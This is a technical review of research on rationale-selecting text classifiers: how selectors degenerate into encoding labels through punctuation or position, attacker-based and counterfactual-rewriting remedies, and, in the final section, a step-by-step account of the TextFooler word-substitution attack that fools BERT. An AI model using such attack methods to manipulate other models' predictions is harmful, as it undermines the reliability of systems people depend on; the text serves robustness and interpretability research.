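Their remedy is a third model, the complement predictor, which is trained to predict the label from the hidden words. Training penalises the selector unless the complement predictor does worse than the main predictor by some margin. This raised the match with human annotations from 68.4% back to 85.7% for the selector with access to a predicted label, and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the penalty also pushes the selector to show every word that predicts the label, including words that are only spuriously correlated with it. In a task about the relation between "software" and "company", for example, the selector also showed the word "loans".

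### Independence before and after selection

Liu and colleagues traced degeneration to a statistical mistake in how researchers had interpreted the training objective. They call a pattern $T$ trivial if it is independent of the label in the original data, so that $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$. The predictor trains only on the text that the selector picks, and a trivial pattern can depend on the label in those selections even though it is independent of the label in the full reviews. Maximising the information that the rationale gives about the label can therefore fail to rule out trivial patterns, although in theory they give none.

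A hypothetical dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, each containing both a full stop and a comma. The selector shows one punctuation mark from each review. It picks the full stop from 90 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones, and the comma from the rest.

| | Positive | Negative | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contain a full stop | 100 | 100 | 50% |
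| Reviews from which the selector shows a full stop | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Reviews from which the selector shows a comma | 10 | 90 | 10% |

In the reviews themselves, a full stop gives no information about the label. Selection adds a correlation, so among the selections a full stop gives about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. A predictor that answers "positive" to a full stop and "negative" to a comma is right 90% of the time without receiving an opinion word.

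In Liu and colleagues' notation, $Y \perp Z$ does not imply $Y \perp Z \mid g$, where $Y$ is the label, $Z$ is the candidate rationale and $g$ is the selector. Training sets the selector's parameters using both the patterns it shows and the labels, so the selector is a common effect of the two. Conditioning on a common effect can make independent causes dependent. For example, "the review contains a full stop" and "the selector shows the full stop" are different events, and only the first is independent of the label.

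The correlation can grow from a very small imbalance. Suppose that early in training the selector, by chance, shows the full stop from 52 positive and 48 negative reviews. The predictor learns to assign a 52% probability of positive sentiment when it sees a full stop, and 48% when it sees a comma. For a positive review, the cross-entropy loss is then 0.654 if the selector shows the full stop and 0.734 if it shows the comma. Training therefore pushes the selector to show more full stops from positive reviews. This makes the predictor more confident, which widens the difference in loss and pushes the selector harder in the same direction. Showing real opinion words would also lower the loss, so the outcome depends partly on which pattern the predictor learns first.

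A second paper from the same group, *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), found that the selector does settle early. After about 100 passes through the beer-appearance data, its selections changed by only about 4% from one training step to the next, or about two words per review. Training accuracy kept rising after that, but accuracy on held-out reviews and agreement with human annotators did not.

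Liu and colleagues give a real example, which they admit is cherry-picked, where the model correctly labelled a review as positive about a beer's appearance and the rationale was a single full stop. This rationale accurately shows what the predictor received, but it doesn't describe the whole model, because the selector had to use the words hidden from the predictor to decide which mark to show. It also doesn't explain why people call a review positive, which is what Liu and colleagues want a rationale to do.

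### Training the predictor against an attacker

In the worked example, the full stop also occurs in every negative review. So a different selector could show it from those reviews and make the predictor answer "positive" to all of them. Liu and colleagues' remedy, A2I (short for "attack to inspection and instruction"), trains a second selector to do this, and they call it the attacker. With two classes coded 0 and 1, its loss is

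$$\min_{a}\; H_c\big(1 - Y,\; p(a(X))\big)$$

where $a(X)$ is the attacker's selection, $p$ is the predictor and $H_c$ is cross-entropy. The loss is low when the predictor gives the wrong label. The main selector and the predictor then train on

$$\min_{g,\,p}\; H_c\big(Y,\; p(g(X))\big) \;+\; \min_{p}\; H_c\big([0.5,\, 0.5],\; p(a(X))\big)$$

The left-hand term is the usual objective. The right-hand term updates only the predictor, training it to assign each class a probability of 50%, its share of the training data, on any text the attacker selects. Training alternates between the two formulas. With $n$ classes, the attacker aims for a randomly chosen wrong class, and the predictor's target is $1/n$ for each class. The attacker has a length penalty but no coherence penalty, because Liu and colleagues expect trivial patterns to be scattered through the text.

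The full stop illustrates the combined effect of the two losses. The selector shows it to the predictor 90 times with a positive label and 10 times with a negative one. The attacker takes it from all 100 negative reviews and shows it to the predictor with a target of even odds each time. The predictor's best response to a full stop is then to predict a $(90 + 50)/200 = 70\%$ chance that the review is positive, down from 90%. This makes the full stop less useful as a code for positive sentiment, so training pushes the selector more strongly towards other evidence.

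Chang, Zhang and colleagues had already used much the same idea in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019). In their system, one selector picks words that support a text's true label, while an opposing selector is trained to find similar-looking words in texts of the other class. Punctuation is easy to match because both classes contain it, so it is a poor choice for the first selector.

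### Reviews with mixed sentiment

An attacker can also find real evidence. A reviewer who dislikes how a beer looks may still praise its thick foam, and the attacker can show the predictor that praise. The predictor would then learn to assign equal probability to positive and negative sentiment for a phrase that really is positive.

Liu and colleagues answer this with Assumption 4.1, which states that a positive indicator $r_+$ appears at least as often in positive texts as in negative ones:

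$$P(r_+ \mid Y=1) \;\geq\; P(r_+ \mid Y=0)$$

Call these two probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$. If the selector shows $r_+$ whenever it occurs in a positive text, and the attacker shows it whenever it occurs in a negative one, the predictor's loss is lowest when it gives $r_+$ a probability of being positive equal to

$$q = 1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}$$

When $P_1 \geq P_2$, this is at least 0.75, so real praise still counts as positive.

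The assumption is mild, but the proof shows less than it seems to, because a full stop also satisfies the assumption. It occurs in every text of both classes, so $P_1 = P_2 = 1$. If the selector showed the full stop from every positive review and from no negative one, the formula would again give $q = 0.75$. The remedy would lower confidence, but the full stop would still signal a positive review.

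With the attacker, real evidence has an advantage over punctuation because the other class contains less of it. If a kind of praise occurs in every positive review and in 20% of negative ones, $q$ is about 0.92, and the selector's cross-entropy for showing it is 0.09, compared with 0.29 for the full stop. Without the attacker, a perfect punctuation code would have zero cross-entropy, so training would not favour the praise. The advantage shrinks as reviews become more mixed. If 60% of negative reviews contain the praise, its cross-entropy rises to 0.21.

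Liu and colleagues also argue that some of these attacks are useful. If the task is to judge appearance, a complaint about taste is irrelevant, and the predictor learns to ignore it when an attacker selects it. This seems right for reviews that cover several aspects, but it doesn't address reviews that both praise and criticize the beer's appearance.

### Random fragments and memorisation

The observation that prompted the paper came from a selector trained only with the penalties on its selections, so nothing pushed it towards words that predict the label. It selected about 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments from beer-aroma reviews reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. When Liu and colleagues gave the same fragments to the predictor trained on full reviews, it scored only about 58%. They concluded that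 the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to treat trivial patterns as evidence.

The experiment doesn't fit the theory very well. The theory requires the selector's choice to depend on the label, as it does in the worked example, but in the experiment nothing rewarded the selector for distinguishing positive from negative reviews. If its choices had depended on the label by accident, it would have made similar choices on new reviews, and the predictor would have stayed accurate. Instead, the predictor generalised poorly to the held-out reviews, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ease of overfitting to trivial patterns.

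Memorisation is a simpler explanation. Aroma reviews in the training set average 144 words, so a 10% fragment has about 14, usually enough to identify one review among the 30,338. If the selector picks mostly the same words from a review each time, a network can memorise each fragment's label even when no pattern is more common in one class than the other.

Liu, Deng and colleagues ran a related experiment on beer appearance, but drew new random fragments for every pass through the data, which makes memorisation much harder. The model failed completely, which they attribute to the lack of relevant words in random fragments. That is plausible, but the model would also fail if success depended on memorising the fragments.

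The 58% figure may also be low partly because the full-text predictor had never seen broken fragments. When Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on random 10% selections from beer reviews, it reached 65.7% on appearance. Random fragments may contain somewhat more usable sentiment than 58% suggests, although the two experiments concern different aspects of the beer.

The 2019 experiment with the predicted label is better evidence that selection can create a correlation. Its predictor stayed accurate on reviews outside the training data while the rationales got worse, which memorisation can't explain. But the experiment's conditions strongly favoured a code, so we can't infer from it how often an ordinary selector develops one.

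*Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) avoids the feedback between the model's two parts by training them separately with a genetic search. It reports better results than several competing models on one synthetic and one real dataset. Separate training should stop a small early imbalance from growing as described above. But if the search scores selectors by the accuracy they make possible, a selector that encodes the label would still score well.

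### Attack success rates

In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues measured how often the attacker's selection made the predictor give the wrong label, which they call the attack success rate. They trained an attacker alongside an ordinary rationale model, without using the attacker's selections to correct the predictor. The success rate was very high on all three beer datasets. With A2I, it was around 50%, about what random answers would give.

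They take the high rate as a sign that the ordinary predictor had learned trivial patterns. Their theory supports the reverse, that if the predictor relies on such a pattern, a sufficiently flexible attacker will succeed. An attack can also succeed for other reasons. A review may criticise a beer's appearance and praise its taste, and an attacker that selects the praise will fool a predictor that responds to positive words in general. Because the attacker has no coherence penalty, it can also select "good" from "not good", or combine distant words into a phrase the reviewer never wrote.

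One useful control would be to attack a classifier trained on full reviews, without a selector. A similar success rate would mean that the attacks reveal little about correlations created by selection. Another control would be to ask people to judge the sentiment of the attacker's selections. If they could usually identify the opposite sentiment, the attacker would be finding real evidence instead of a code.

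The fall to about 50% shows that A2I achieved its training objective, since the predictor was trained to give even odds on this attacker's selections. It is less clear that the predictor had stopped using trivial patterns altogether. Training a new attacker from scratch against the finished predictor would be a harder test.

### Agreement with human annotators

If A2I steers the selector away from meaningless tokens, its rationales should overlap more with the words that people marked as evidence. Liu and colleagues measured this overlap with an F1 score out of 100. Prediction accuracy would be a poor measure, because a model can predict accurately even when its selector uses meaningless tokens as a code for the label. On Hotel-Service, a set of hotel reviews labelled for service, the ordinary model was already 97.5% accurate, but its F1 was 33.5.

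They ran each text experiment with a single random seed, which fixes the model's starting values and other random choices in training. Liu, Deng and colleagues later included both models in a comparison that reports standard deviations across runs, given in brackets below. The models in that comparison selected about 15% of the words instead of about 10%.

| Dataset | Ordinary, one seed | A2I, one seed | Ordinary, repeated | A2I, repeated |
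|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer-Appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 66.5 (2.1) | 67.1 (1.3) |
| Beer-Aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 65.8 (10.4) | 67.6 (2.5) |
| Beer-Palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 51.2 (4.0) | 55.8 (4.1) |
| Hotel-Location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 52.6 (1.9) | 53.1 (2.2) |
| Hotel-Service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 46.8 (1.4) | 47.1 (1.5) |
| Hotel-Cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 35.6 (0.8) | 36.5 (0.7) |

The largest gain in the original paper, 13.6 points on Hotel-Service, shrank to 0.3 in the repeated runs, and the nine-point gain on Beer-Appearance shrank to 0.6. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because showing more words changes the scores, but the large gains look unreliable. The ordinary model's hotel scores in the single-seed comparison also came from an earlier paper, so they may reflect differences in set-up. In the repeated runs, only the gains on Beer-Palate and Hotel-Cleanliness are larger than the standard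 deviations.

Liu and colleagues also added the attacker to *FR* (2022), an earlier method from the same group that discourages degeneration by making the selector and predictor share one text encoder. A2I raised F1 in all 12 comparisons with the ordinary model and all 12 with FR, counting three selection lengths for beer and one for hotels. These comparisons share their data and seed, so they are far from independent, but together with the repeated runs they support a small average improvement.

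A better F1 score doesn't show that removing an added correlation caused the improvement. A simpler method from Liu, Deng and colleagues randomly swaps about 30% of the shown words for hidden ones during training. It has no attacker, but it scored higher than A2I on all six datasets, reaching 72.0 on Beer-Appearance and 59.9 on Beer-Palate. Random swaps would disrupt a punctuation code, but they would also reduce ordinary overfitting, so the scores can't separate the two effects.

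The beer scores also barely reflect how a model handles negative reviews. The annotated test set for Beer-Appearance contains 923 positive reviews and 13 negative ones, although the training set is balanced. A model could score well on this test set while giving meaningless rationales for nearly every negative review.

Liu and colleagues did use five seeds for two graph datasets, where the selector picks nodes instead of words. F1 rose from 36.4 to 40.0 on one and from 43.2 to 44.6 on the other, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 3.8 points. This is some evidence that the method also works on data other than text, though the gains are again modest.

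Most of the text results come from small recurrent networks. With BERT, A2I raised FR's score on Beer-Appearance from 26.4 to 33.6, but the recurrent versions scored 50.8 and 57.7. The stronger language model gave worse rationales, as one would expect if capable selectors find codes more easily. However, the BERT experiments left out the coherence penalty, which could account for some of the drop.

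Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, by having it output a label and quote its evidence. With two worked examples in the prompt, it scored 15.7 on Beer-Appearance. After fine-tuning on the labels, it scored 60.2, slightly above A2I's 57.8 at 10% of words shown, but it scored below A2I on Beer-Aroma and Beer-Palate. In the published examples, the label comes before the quotation, so there is no incentive to use punctuation as a code, but the label may not depend on the quoted words.

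## Rewriting reviews to repair a faulty word selector

A selector can also fail by choosing meaningful words about the wrong aspect. Beers that smell good usually taste good too, so a model trained to predict smell ratings can do well by using comments about taste. This correlation is already in the reviews, but it is spurious for this task because comments about taste don't describe smell. Plyler, Green and Chi (2021), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, tried to remove it by rewriting reviews automatically, using the selector to choose which words to change.

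The method first trains an ordinary selector and predictor on reviews labelled positive or negative for smell. The selector marks 10% of the words in each review. An editor replaces only those words with text that suits the opposite label, and the new review gets that label. The editor consists of two gap-filling language models, one for positive text and one for negative. Both are trained to produce text that the first selector and predictor assign to the intended label and that another model can't distinguish from real reviews. A second selector and predictor are then trained on both the original and rewritten reviews.

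In one published example, the editor changes a comment on a beer's smell from "a bit of grain, fairly mild" to "caramel malt and toffee dominate the nose" and leaves the comments on colour and taste the same. If the editor did this correctly for every review, each comment on taste would appear once with each label, and only the comments on smell would still predict the smell rating. This would not require anyone to mark the evidence in the training data.

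### Choosing the wrong sentence

For example, a review might read "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic" and be labelled positive for smell. If the selector picks the first sentence, the rewrite is "This beer smells terrible. It tastes fantastic", labelled negative. Between the two versions, only the smell comment changes with the label.

If the selector picks the second sentence by mistake, the rewrite is "This beer smells great. It tastes terrible", which is wrongly labeled negative for smell. Worse, in this pair the taste comment predicts the label perfectly and the smell comment doesn't predict it at all.

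Let $X_1$ be the smell text, $X_2$ the taste text, $Y$ the smell label and $\alpha$ the share of reviews in which the selector wrongly picks the taste text. With a superscript $a$ for the combined data, Plyler and colleagues derive

$$P(Y^a \mid X_1^a) = \alpha P(Y) + (1-\alpha)P(Y \mid X_1)$$

$$P(Y^a \mid X_2^a) = (1-\alpha)P(Y) + \alpha P(Y \mid X_2)$$

Suppose the two labels are equally common, the smell text matches the label in 90% of the original reviews, and the taste text matches it in 85%.

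| Data | Smell text agrees with label | Taste text agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Combined, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Combined, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.66 | 0.71 |

When $\alpha$ is 0.6, both correlations are weaker than in the originals, but taste is now the better predictor of the smell label. The second selector, trained on these data, will therefore favour taste.

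Plyler and colleagues call the rewriting successful if it removes more information about the label from the unwanted text than from the wanted text. If $\Delta I$ is the information lost, measured in bits, the criterion is

$$\Delta I_{X_2,Y} - \Delta I_{X_1,Y} > 0$$

In the example, when $\alpha$ is 0.2, the taste text loses 0.38 bits and the smell text loses 0.21, so the rewriting succeeds. When $\alpha$ is 0.6, the taste text loses 0.26 bits and the smell text loses 0.46, so it fails. The two losses are equal when $\alpha$ is about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 0.53, smell is still the better predictor, but its lead is smaller than before the rewriting.

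The selector has to be much more accurate when the unwanted correlation is weak. If taste agreed with the smell label in only 60% of the originals, the rewriting would fail once the selector was wrong in more than about 2% of reviews. There would be little unwanted correlation to remove, and each mistake would still damage the wanted correlation.

### Why a nonsensical rewrite can help

Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, point out that rewriting usually helped in the earlier experiments, even though by this analysis the first selectors were too inaccurate for it to help. They argue that the analysis was too pessimistic because it assumed the editor always replaces a selected taste sentence with another one about taste.

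The editor might instead insert a sentence about smell, giving "This beer smells great. It smells terrible", labelled negative. The two smell comments contradict each other, so they don't clearly indicate the label, and the review no longer contains a taste comment that agrees with the label. The original review stays in the data with both correlations intact, so each correlation keeps half its strength across the pair.

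| Sentence removed | Sentence inserted | Smell correlation kept | Taste correlation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | Smell | All | None |
| Taste | Smell | Half | Half |
| Smell | Taste | Half | Half |
| Taste | Taste | None | All |

Let $\beta$ be the rate at which the inserted text concerns the right aspect. Averaging over the four cases gives Plyler and Chi's formulas:

$$P(Y^a \mid X_1^a) = \frac{1+\alpha-\beta}{2}P(Y) + \frac{1-\alpha+\beta}{2}P(Y \mid X_1)$$

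$$P(Y^a \mid X_2^a) = \frac{1-\alpha+\beta}{2}P(Y) + \frac{1+\alpha-\beta}{2}P(Y \mid X_2)$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the smell text matches the label 76% of the time and the taste text 62%. Smell is again the better predictor, even though the selector was wrong in most reviews.

However, when Plyler and Chi analyse repeated rewriting, they assume that $\beta = 1-\alpha$, because the inserted sentences come from the same selector and should be wrong equally often. The formulas then reduce to the earlier ones, and the figures for $\alpha = 0.6$ are again 0.66 and 0.71. Some wrong selections do less damage, but some correct selections receive a sentence about taste, and the two effects cancel. Nonsensical rewrites help only if the inserted text is right more often than the selection.

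Plyler and Chi try to achieve this by inserting only sentences from reviews that the model classified correctly, and only from the 10% in each class with the most confident predictions. This should help if the predictor has mostly learned about smell. If it relies on taste, its most confident predictions will probably come from emphatic comments about taste.

### Repeating the process

If the second selector is better than the first, it can produce better rewrites. Plyler and colleagues had suggested repeating the process for this reason, and Plyler and Chi do so as follows:

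1. Train a selector and predictor on the original reviews.
2. Use that selector to rewrite the original reviews and flip their labels.
3. Train a new selector and predictor on the originals and the rewrites.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new selector until further training no longer improves it.

Each round rewrites the original reviews, so bad rewrites don't accumulate in the data. A mistake can persist only through the selector, whose error rate changes according to

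$$\alpha_{k+1} = R(J(\alpha_k))$$

Here $J$ gives the difference in information between the wanted and unwanted text after rewriting, and $R$ gives the expected error of a selector trained on $n$ examples with that difference. Plyler and Chi's theorem states that, with enough examples and a starting error below some threshold $\alpha_T$, the error falls to the level expected if the unwanted text gave no information about the label. If the starting error is above the threshold, the error rises towards a different fixed point, where the wanted text gives no information about the label.

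Their worked example uses the same probabilities, 0.90 and 0.85, and 35 training examples. A normal approximation to their simulation puts the threshold at about 0.55. The first selector has an expected error of 0.27, which falls to about 0.03 after one round and nearly to zero after two. If the error starts at 0.60, it rises to 0.67, then 0.83, then 0.98. Rewriting with the last selector would produce data in which taste agrees with the smell label 84% of the time and smell only 51%. The mistake becomes entrenched because each selector determines the training data for the next one.

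*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained repeatedly on their own answers to addition problems. The models tolerated wrong answers in the training data up to a threshold, but over further rounds they became less accurate on the problems they had got wrong.

The convergence theorem concerns average behaviour, which can hide failures in individual runs. In the simulation behind $R$, each selector chooses either smell or taste for the whole dataset, and 0.27 is the share of simulated selectors that choose taste. The convergence argument instead uses 0.27 as the share of reviews that a single selector gets wrong. If real selectors made the same all-or-nothing choice, 27% of runs would start with an error of 1 and almost never recover. Plyler and Chi acknowledge that their theory leaves out the randomness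 of training. Real selectors can be wrong on only some reviews, so the actual risk is probably lower than 27%, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

The implementation may also reinforce mistakes in a way that the formulas omit. To limit the size of the combined data, Plyler and Chi keep the original reviews with the smallest prediction errors. A predictor that relies on taste will tend to have large errors on beers that smell good and taste bad, so this step would drop the reviews that could correct the predictor.

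### Results on beer, hotels and generated reviews

Both papers measure precision, the percentage of selected text that human annotators marked as evidence for the right aspect. They use these annotations only for testing. The earlier paper's "correlated" beer datasets keep the natural links between aspects, while its "decorrelated" ones contain reviews chosen to weaken them. The control in the middle column of results uses the same kind of editor to rewrite the selected words without changing the label.

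| Dataset | No rewrites | Label kept | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel location | 26.1 | 31.4 | 39.8 |
| Beer appearance, correlated | 56.3 | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Beer smell, correlated | 45.4 | 41.7 | 61.8 |
| Beer palate, correlated | 35.0 | 32.4 | 41.2 |
| Beer appearance, decorrelated | 86.9 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Beer smell, decorrelated | 79.7 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Beer palate, decorrelated | 46.4 | 66.0 | 67.8 |

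On the correlated beer data, precision rose when the label was flipped and fell when it was kept, which is good evidence that flipping helped. On the decorrelated palate data, precision rose by 21 points with flipped labels but by almost 20 with the labels kept, so most of that gain had another cause. Precision fell on the decorrelated appearance data, as expected when there is little unwanted correlation to remove. Each average covers six or nine runs, and results vary a lot between runs, partly because some selectors failed almost completely.

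A simpler editor that replaced the selected words with dictionary antonyms did much worse, with a precision of 12.3% on hotel location and 11.7% on correlated beer smell. Many words have no useful antonym, so this method can flip a review's label without changing its meaning.

The language models can also introduce a spurious correlation. One model writes all the positive insertions and the other all the negative ones, so a phrase that one model overuses will appear mostly with one label. Plyler and colleagues found that the inserted text was less varied than the text it replaced, but they don't report testing whether its style predicted the label.

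Plyler and Chi avoid machine-written insertions by swapping whole sentences. Their selector picks one sentence per review, and the editor replaces it with a selected sentence from a review with the opposite label. The edits take little compute and are usually coherent, but they reuse a small pool of sentences. If half the combined data consists of rewrites, each sentence in the pool appears at least five times on average in every pass through the data, always with the same label in the rewrites, so a predictor could memorise some of them.

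They tested the method on six datasets of human-written reviews and two of reviews generated by Llama 2, a 2023 language model. Yu and colleagues' remedy, the complement penalty, discourages the selector from leaving evidence among the hidden words. The figures are average precision over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Dataset | Complement penalty | No rewrites | One round | Repeated rounds |
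|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 56.4 (11.3) | 47.5 (21.3) | 62.9 (23.1) | 66.6 (17.5) |
| Beer smell | 50.8 (4.0) | 56.0 (10.8) | 77.8 (11.9) | 93.6 (2.8) |
| Beer palate | 30.9 (5.9) | 23.1 (3.9) | 24.7 (5.4) | 37.6 (21.0) |
| Hotel location | 60.3 (6.9) | 71.0 (4.1) | 84.7 (2.2) | 88.0 (0.8) |
| Hotel service | 64.7 (4.0) | 66.8 (4.3) | 70.0 (5.4) | 74.0 (4.5) |
| Hotel cleanliness | 50.5 (7.2) | 55.8 (2.7) | 53.9 (15.7) | 56.0 (17.1) |
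| Headphone connectivity (generated) | 56.9 (4.9) | 50.3 (8.9) | 57.9 (7.6) | 63.2 (5.2) |
| Restaurants (generated) | 41.3 (7.5) | 54.6 (5.0) | 51.5 (11.7) | 57.4 (17.2) |

Repeated rewriting has the highest average on all eight datasets, and the results for beer smell and hotel location are convincing. But on beer palate, hotel cleanliness and restaurants, the standard deviation rose from 3–5 points without rewrites to 17–21 after repeated rounds. Repetition seems to have increased the differences between runs, which would happen if some started below the threshold and others above it. Three runs per dataset are too few to confirm this.

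One of the three restaurant runs settled on an aspect other than food. This may not have been a mistake, because the prompt for generating the reviews specified only an overall score. Plyler and Chi scored the runs on food because most models had converged on it. The headphone data are a better test because the prompt tied the label to connection quality.

The method doesn't prevent the selector from encoding the label in its choice of text. In most cases the selector eventually began to select the first sentence for one class and a later sentence for the other, so position alone revealed the label. Plyler and Chi had to add a separate check that rejects a model if the positions of its selections differ too much between classes.

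### Keeping the new selector close to the first

Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, also use a selector to choose the words for an editor to replace, but they train the next selector differently. Their editor is T5, a language model of about the same age as BERT. The new selector receives each original with its counterfactual, and the training loss includes the penalty

$$\Omega = \|z - z^\star\|^2 + \|\tilde z - \tilde z^\star\|^2$$

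where $z$ and $\tilde z$ mark the words it selects in the original and the counterfactual, $z^\star$ marks the words the first selector chose, and $\tilde z^\star$ marks the words the editor inserted or substituted. The penalty is low when the new selector picks the same evidence as the first one and the corresponding words in the rewrite.

The penalty uses the pairing between the texts, which ordinary retraining does not use, but it also makes the first selector's choice a training target. If that selector picked words about taste instead of smell, the penalty would push the new selector towards taste again. Without the penalty, the new selector could choose differently. The penalty's weight is only 0.001 for film reviews and 0.1 for inference, so the prediction loss could still override it.

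*CREST* reports modest gains. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with human-marked evidence rose from 0.673 to 0.690 for film reviews and from 0.774 to 0.781 for inference. A model trained on film reviews improved from 86.0% to 86.8% on Amazon reviews, a gain of about one standard deviation. But accuracy on Kaushik and colleagues' edited inference pairs fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. None of these datasets has separate labels for different aspects, so the experiments don't show what happens when the first selector picks words about the wrong aspect.

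Treviso and colleagues can also discard rewrites that their own predictor doesn't assign to the intended label. This filter raised the share of film-review rewrites that a separate classifier assigned to the intended label from 75.8% to 86.4%. But if the predictor relied on the same wrong aspect as the selector, the mistaken rewrites would pass the filter.

Newer language models write better text but don't remove this circularity. *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an inference classifier's attention weights to choose three phrases and Qwen2.5 to rewrite them. It keeps a rewrite only if the same classifier's probability for the new label rises by more than 0.7. After retraining, the classifier's F1 score rose from 86.8 to 89.5 on a sample of SNLI, but we can't tell from an ordinary test set whether it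 relies on the right words. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model revise a text until the classifier's prediction changes. If a classifier meant to judge smell relied on comments about taste, changing only those comments would count as a success.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) starts from a list of qualities that should matter, rather than from a learned selector. It concerns reward models, which score language models' answers, and uses a language model to improve or degrade one quality of an answer at a time. Because such an edit may also change irrelevant features, the method adds pairs of answers to a different question and labels them as ties. These pairs are as unnatural as the beer review that contradicts itself, but they train the reward model to ignore differences that don't make an answer better.

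### Checking the first selector

Prediction accuracy won't show whether the first selector is good enough, because the wrong aspect can predict the label well. On hotel location, Plyler and colleagues' models had almost the same accuracy with and without flipped rewrites (78.1% and 78.2%), but rationale precision was 39.8% with them and 26.1% without. On the correlated beer appearance data, the model with better rationales was less accurate (73.3% against 76.4%). Convergence isn't a reliable sign either, since a selector that always picks the wrong aspect is also stable.

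The simplest check is to have a person read a sample of the selections before any rewriting. If 27 out of 100 concern the wrong aspect, the true error rate is probably between 18% and 36%. This would be just good enough in the smell and taste example, but the break-even point depends on how well each aspect predicts the label. Plyler and colleagues note that calculating it exactly would require knowing the correct evidence in every review. They estimated it for beer appearance using "no lacing" to stand in for the wanted text and "light bodied" for the unwanted text.

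It is also useful to record which wrong aspects the selector picks, because the effect of rewriting depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 60% of selections are wrong but are divided equally among three aspects, each as predictive as taste was in the example. After rewriting, each wrong aspect agrees with the label 57% of the time and smell agrees 66% of the time, so smell is still the most predictive. This may partly explain why rewriting sometimes worked with very inaccurate selectors. On beer palate, for example, the first selectors were wrong 77% of the time on average, yet average precision rose.

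A harder test uses reviews that rate one aspect well and another badly. RateBeer, the source of the beer reviews, has separate ratings for smell and taste, so a developer could test the smell model only on beers with a good smell and a bad taste, or the reverse. A model that relied on taste would be wrong on most of them. If a dataset has only one label per review, someone would have to find such reviews and label them by hand.

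## Adversarial word substitution as explanation and as training data

A substitution attack tries to change a model's prediction without changing the text's true label, usually by swapping words for near-synonyms. Plyler and colleagues' editor, by contrast, tries to change a review's true label, and the attacker in A2I only selects words, without replacing them. If a substitution attack works as intended, the result is an adversarial example, and the swapped words show that the model depends on wording that shouldn't matter. Researchers have also added such examples to the training data with their original labels, hoping to make classifiers more robust. Both uses depend on the swaps preserving the text's meaning. If they don't, the model's new prediction may be right and the original label wrong.

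### Ranking, replacing and filtering words

TextFooler, an attack introduced by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is typical. It needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores, and works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the model's score for the correct label $Y$ falls. The importance of word $w$ in text $X$ is $F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$, plus the rise in the new label's score if the deletion changes the prediction. Ignore very common words such as "the".
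2. For the most important word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among word vectors designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Try each candidate in the sentence. Reject it if a sentence encoder, a model that represents whole sentences as vectors, finds the new sentence too dissimilar.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the prediction, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and move on to the next word.

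On MR, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about 17% of the words.

The output of adversarial word substitution looks like an explanation because it identifies a few words whose replacement is enough to change the prediction. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which BERT changed its prediction when "film" became "films" in a sentence telling readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. This is a real fault, since the sentence is just as negative with either word. But TextFooler also changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike" in a positive review. BERT then classified the review as negative, as many people would, so that example shows only that BERT distinguishes praise from criticism.

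### Human judgements and stricter filters

Morris and colleagues propose four constraints on an altered text: it should preserve the original's meaning, add no grammatical errors, overlap enough with the original and not look altered. They tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an earlier attack that also swaps synonyms but searches for them with a genetic algorithm. Crowdworkers rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

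LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some of these errors are clear artefacts. Across 3,115 altered texts, cases of "a" before a plural rose from 20 to 294, and errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328. Judges shown a mix of original MR sentences and TextFooler's versions correctly identified which were altered 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

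Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search with much stricter similarity thresholds and rejects any swap that LanguageTool flags.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
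| MR sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Judges also found the altered MR sentences harder to spot, with an accuracy of 58.8%. The threshold on word similarity caused most of the fall in attack success. Without it, success on MR rose back to 52.9%, whereas dropping the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. So a high success rate can simply mean that an attack has loose filters. But the low rates probably understate BERT's weakness somewhat, because strict thresholds also reject some good substitutions.

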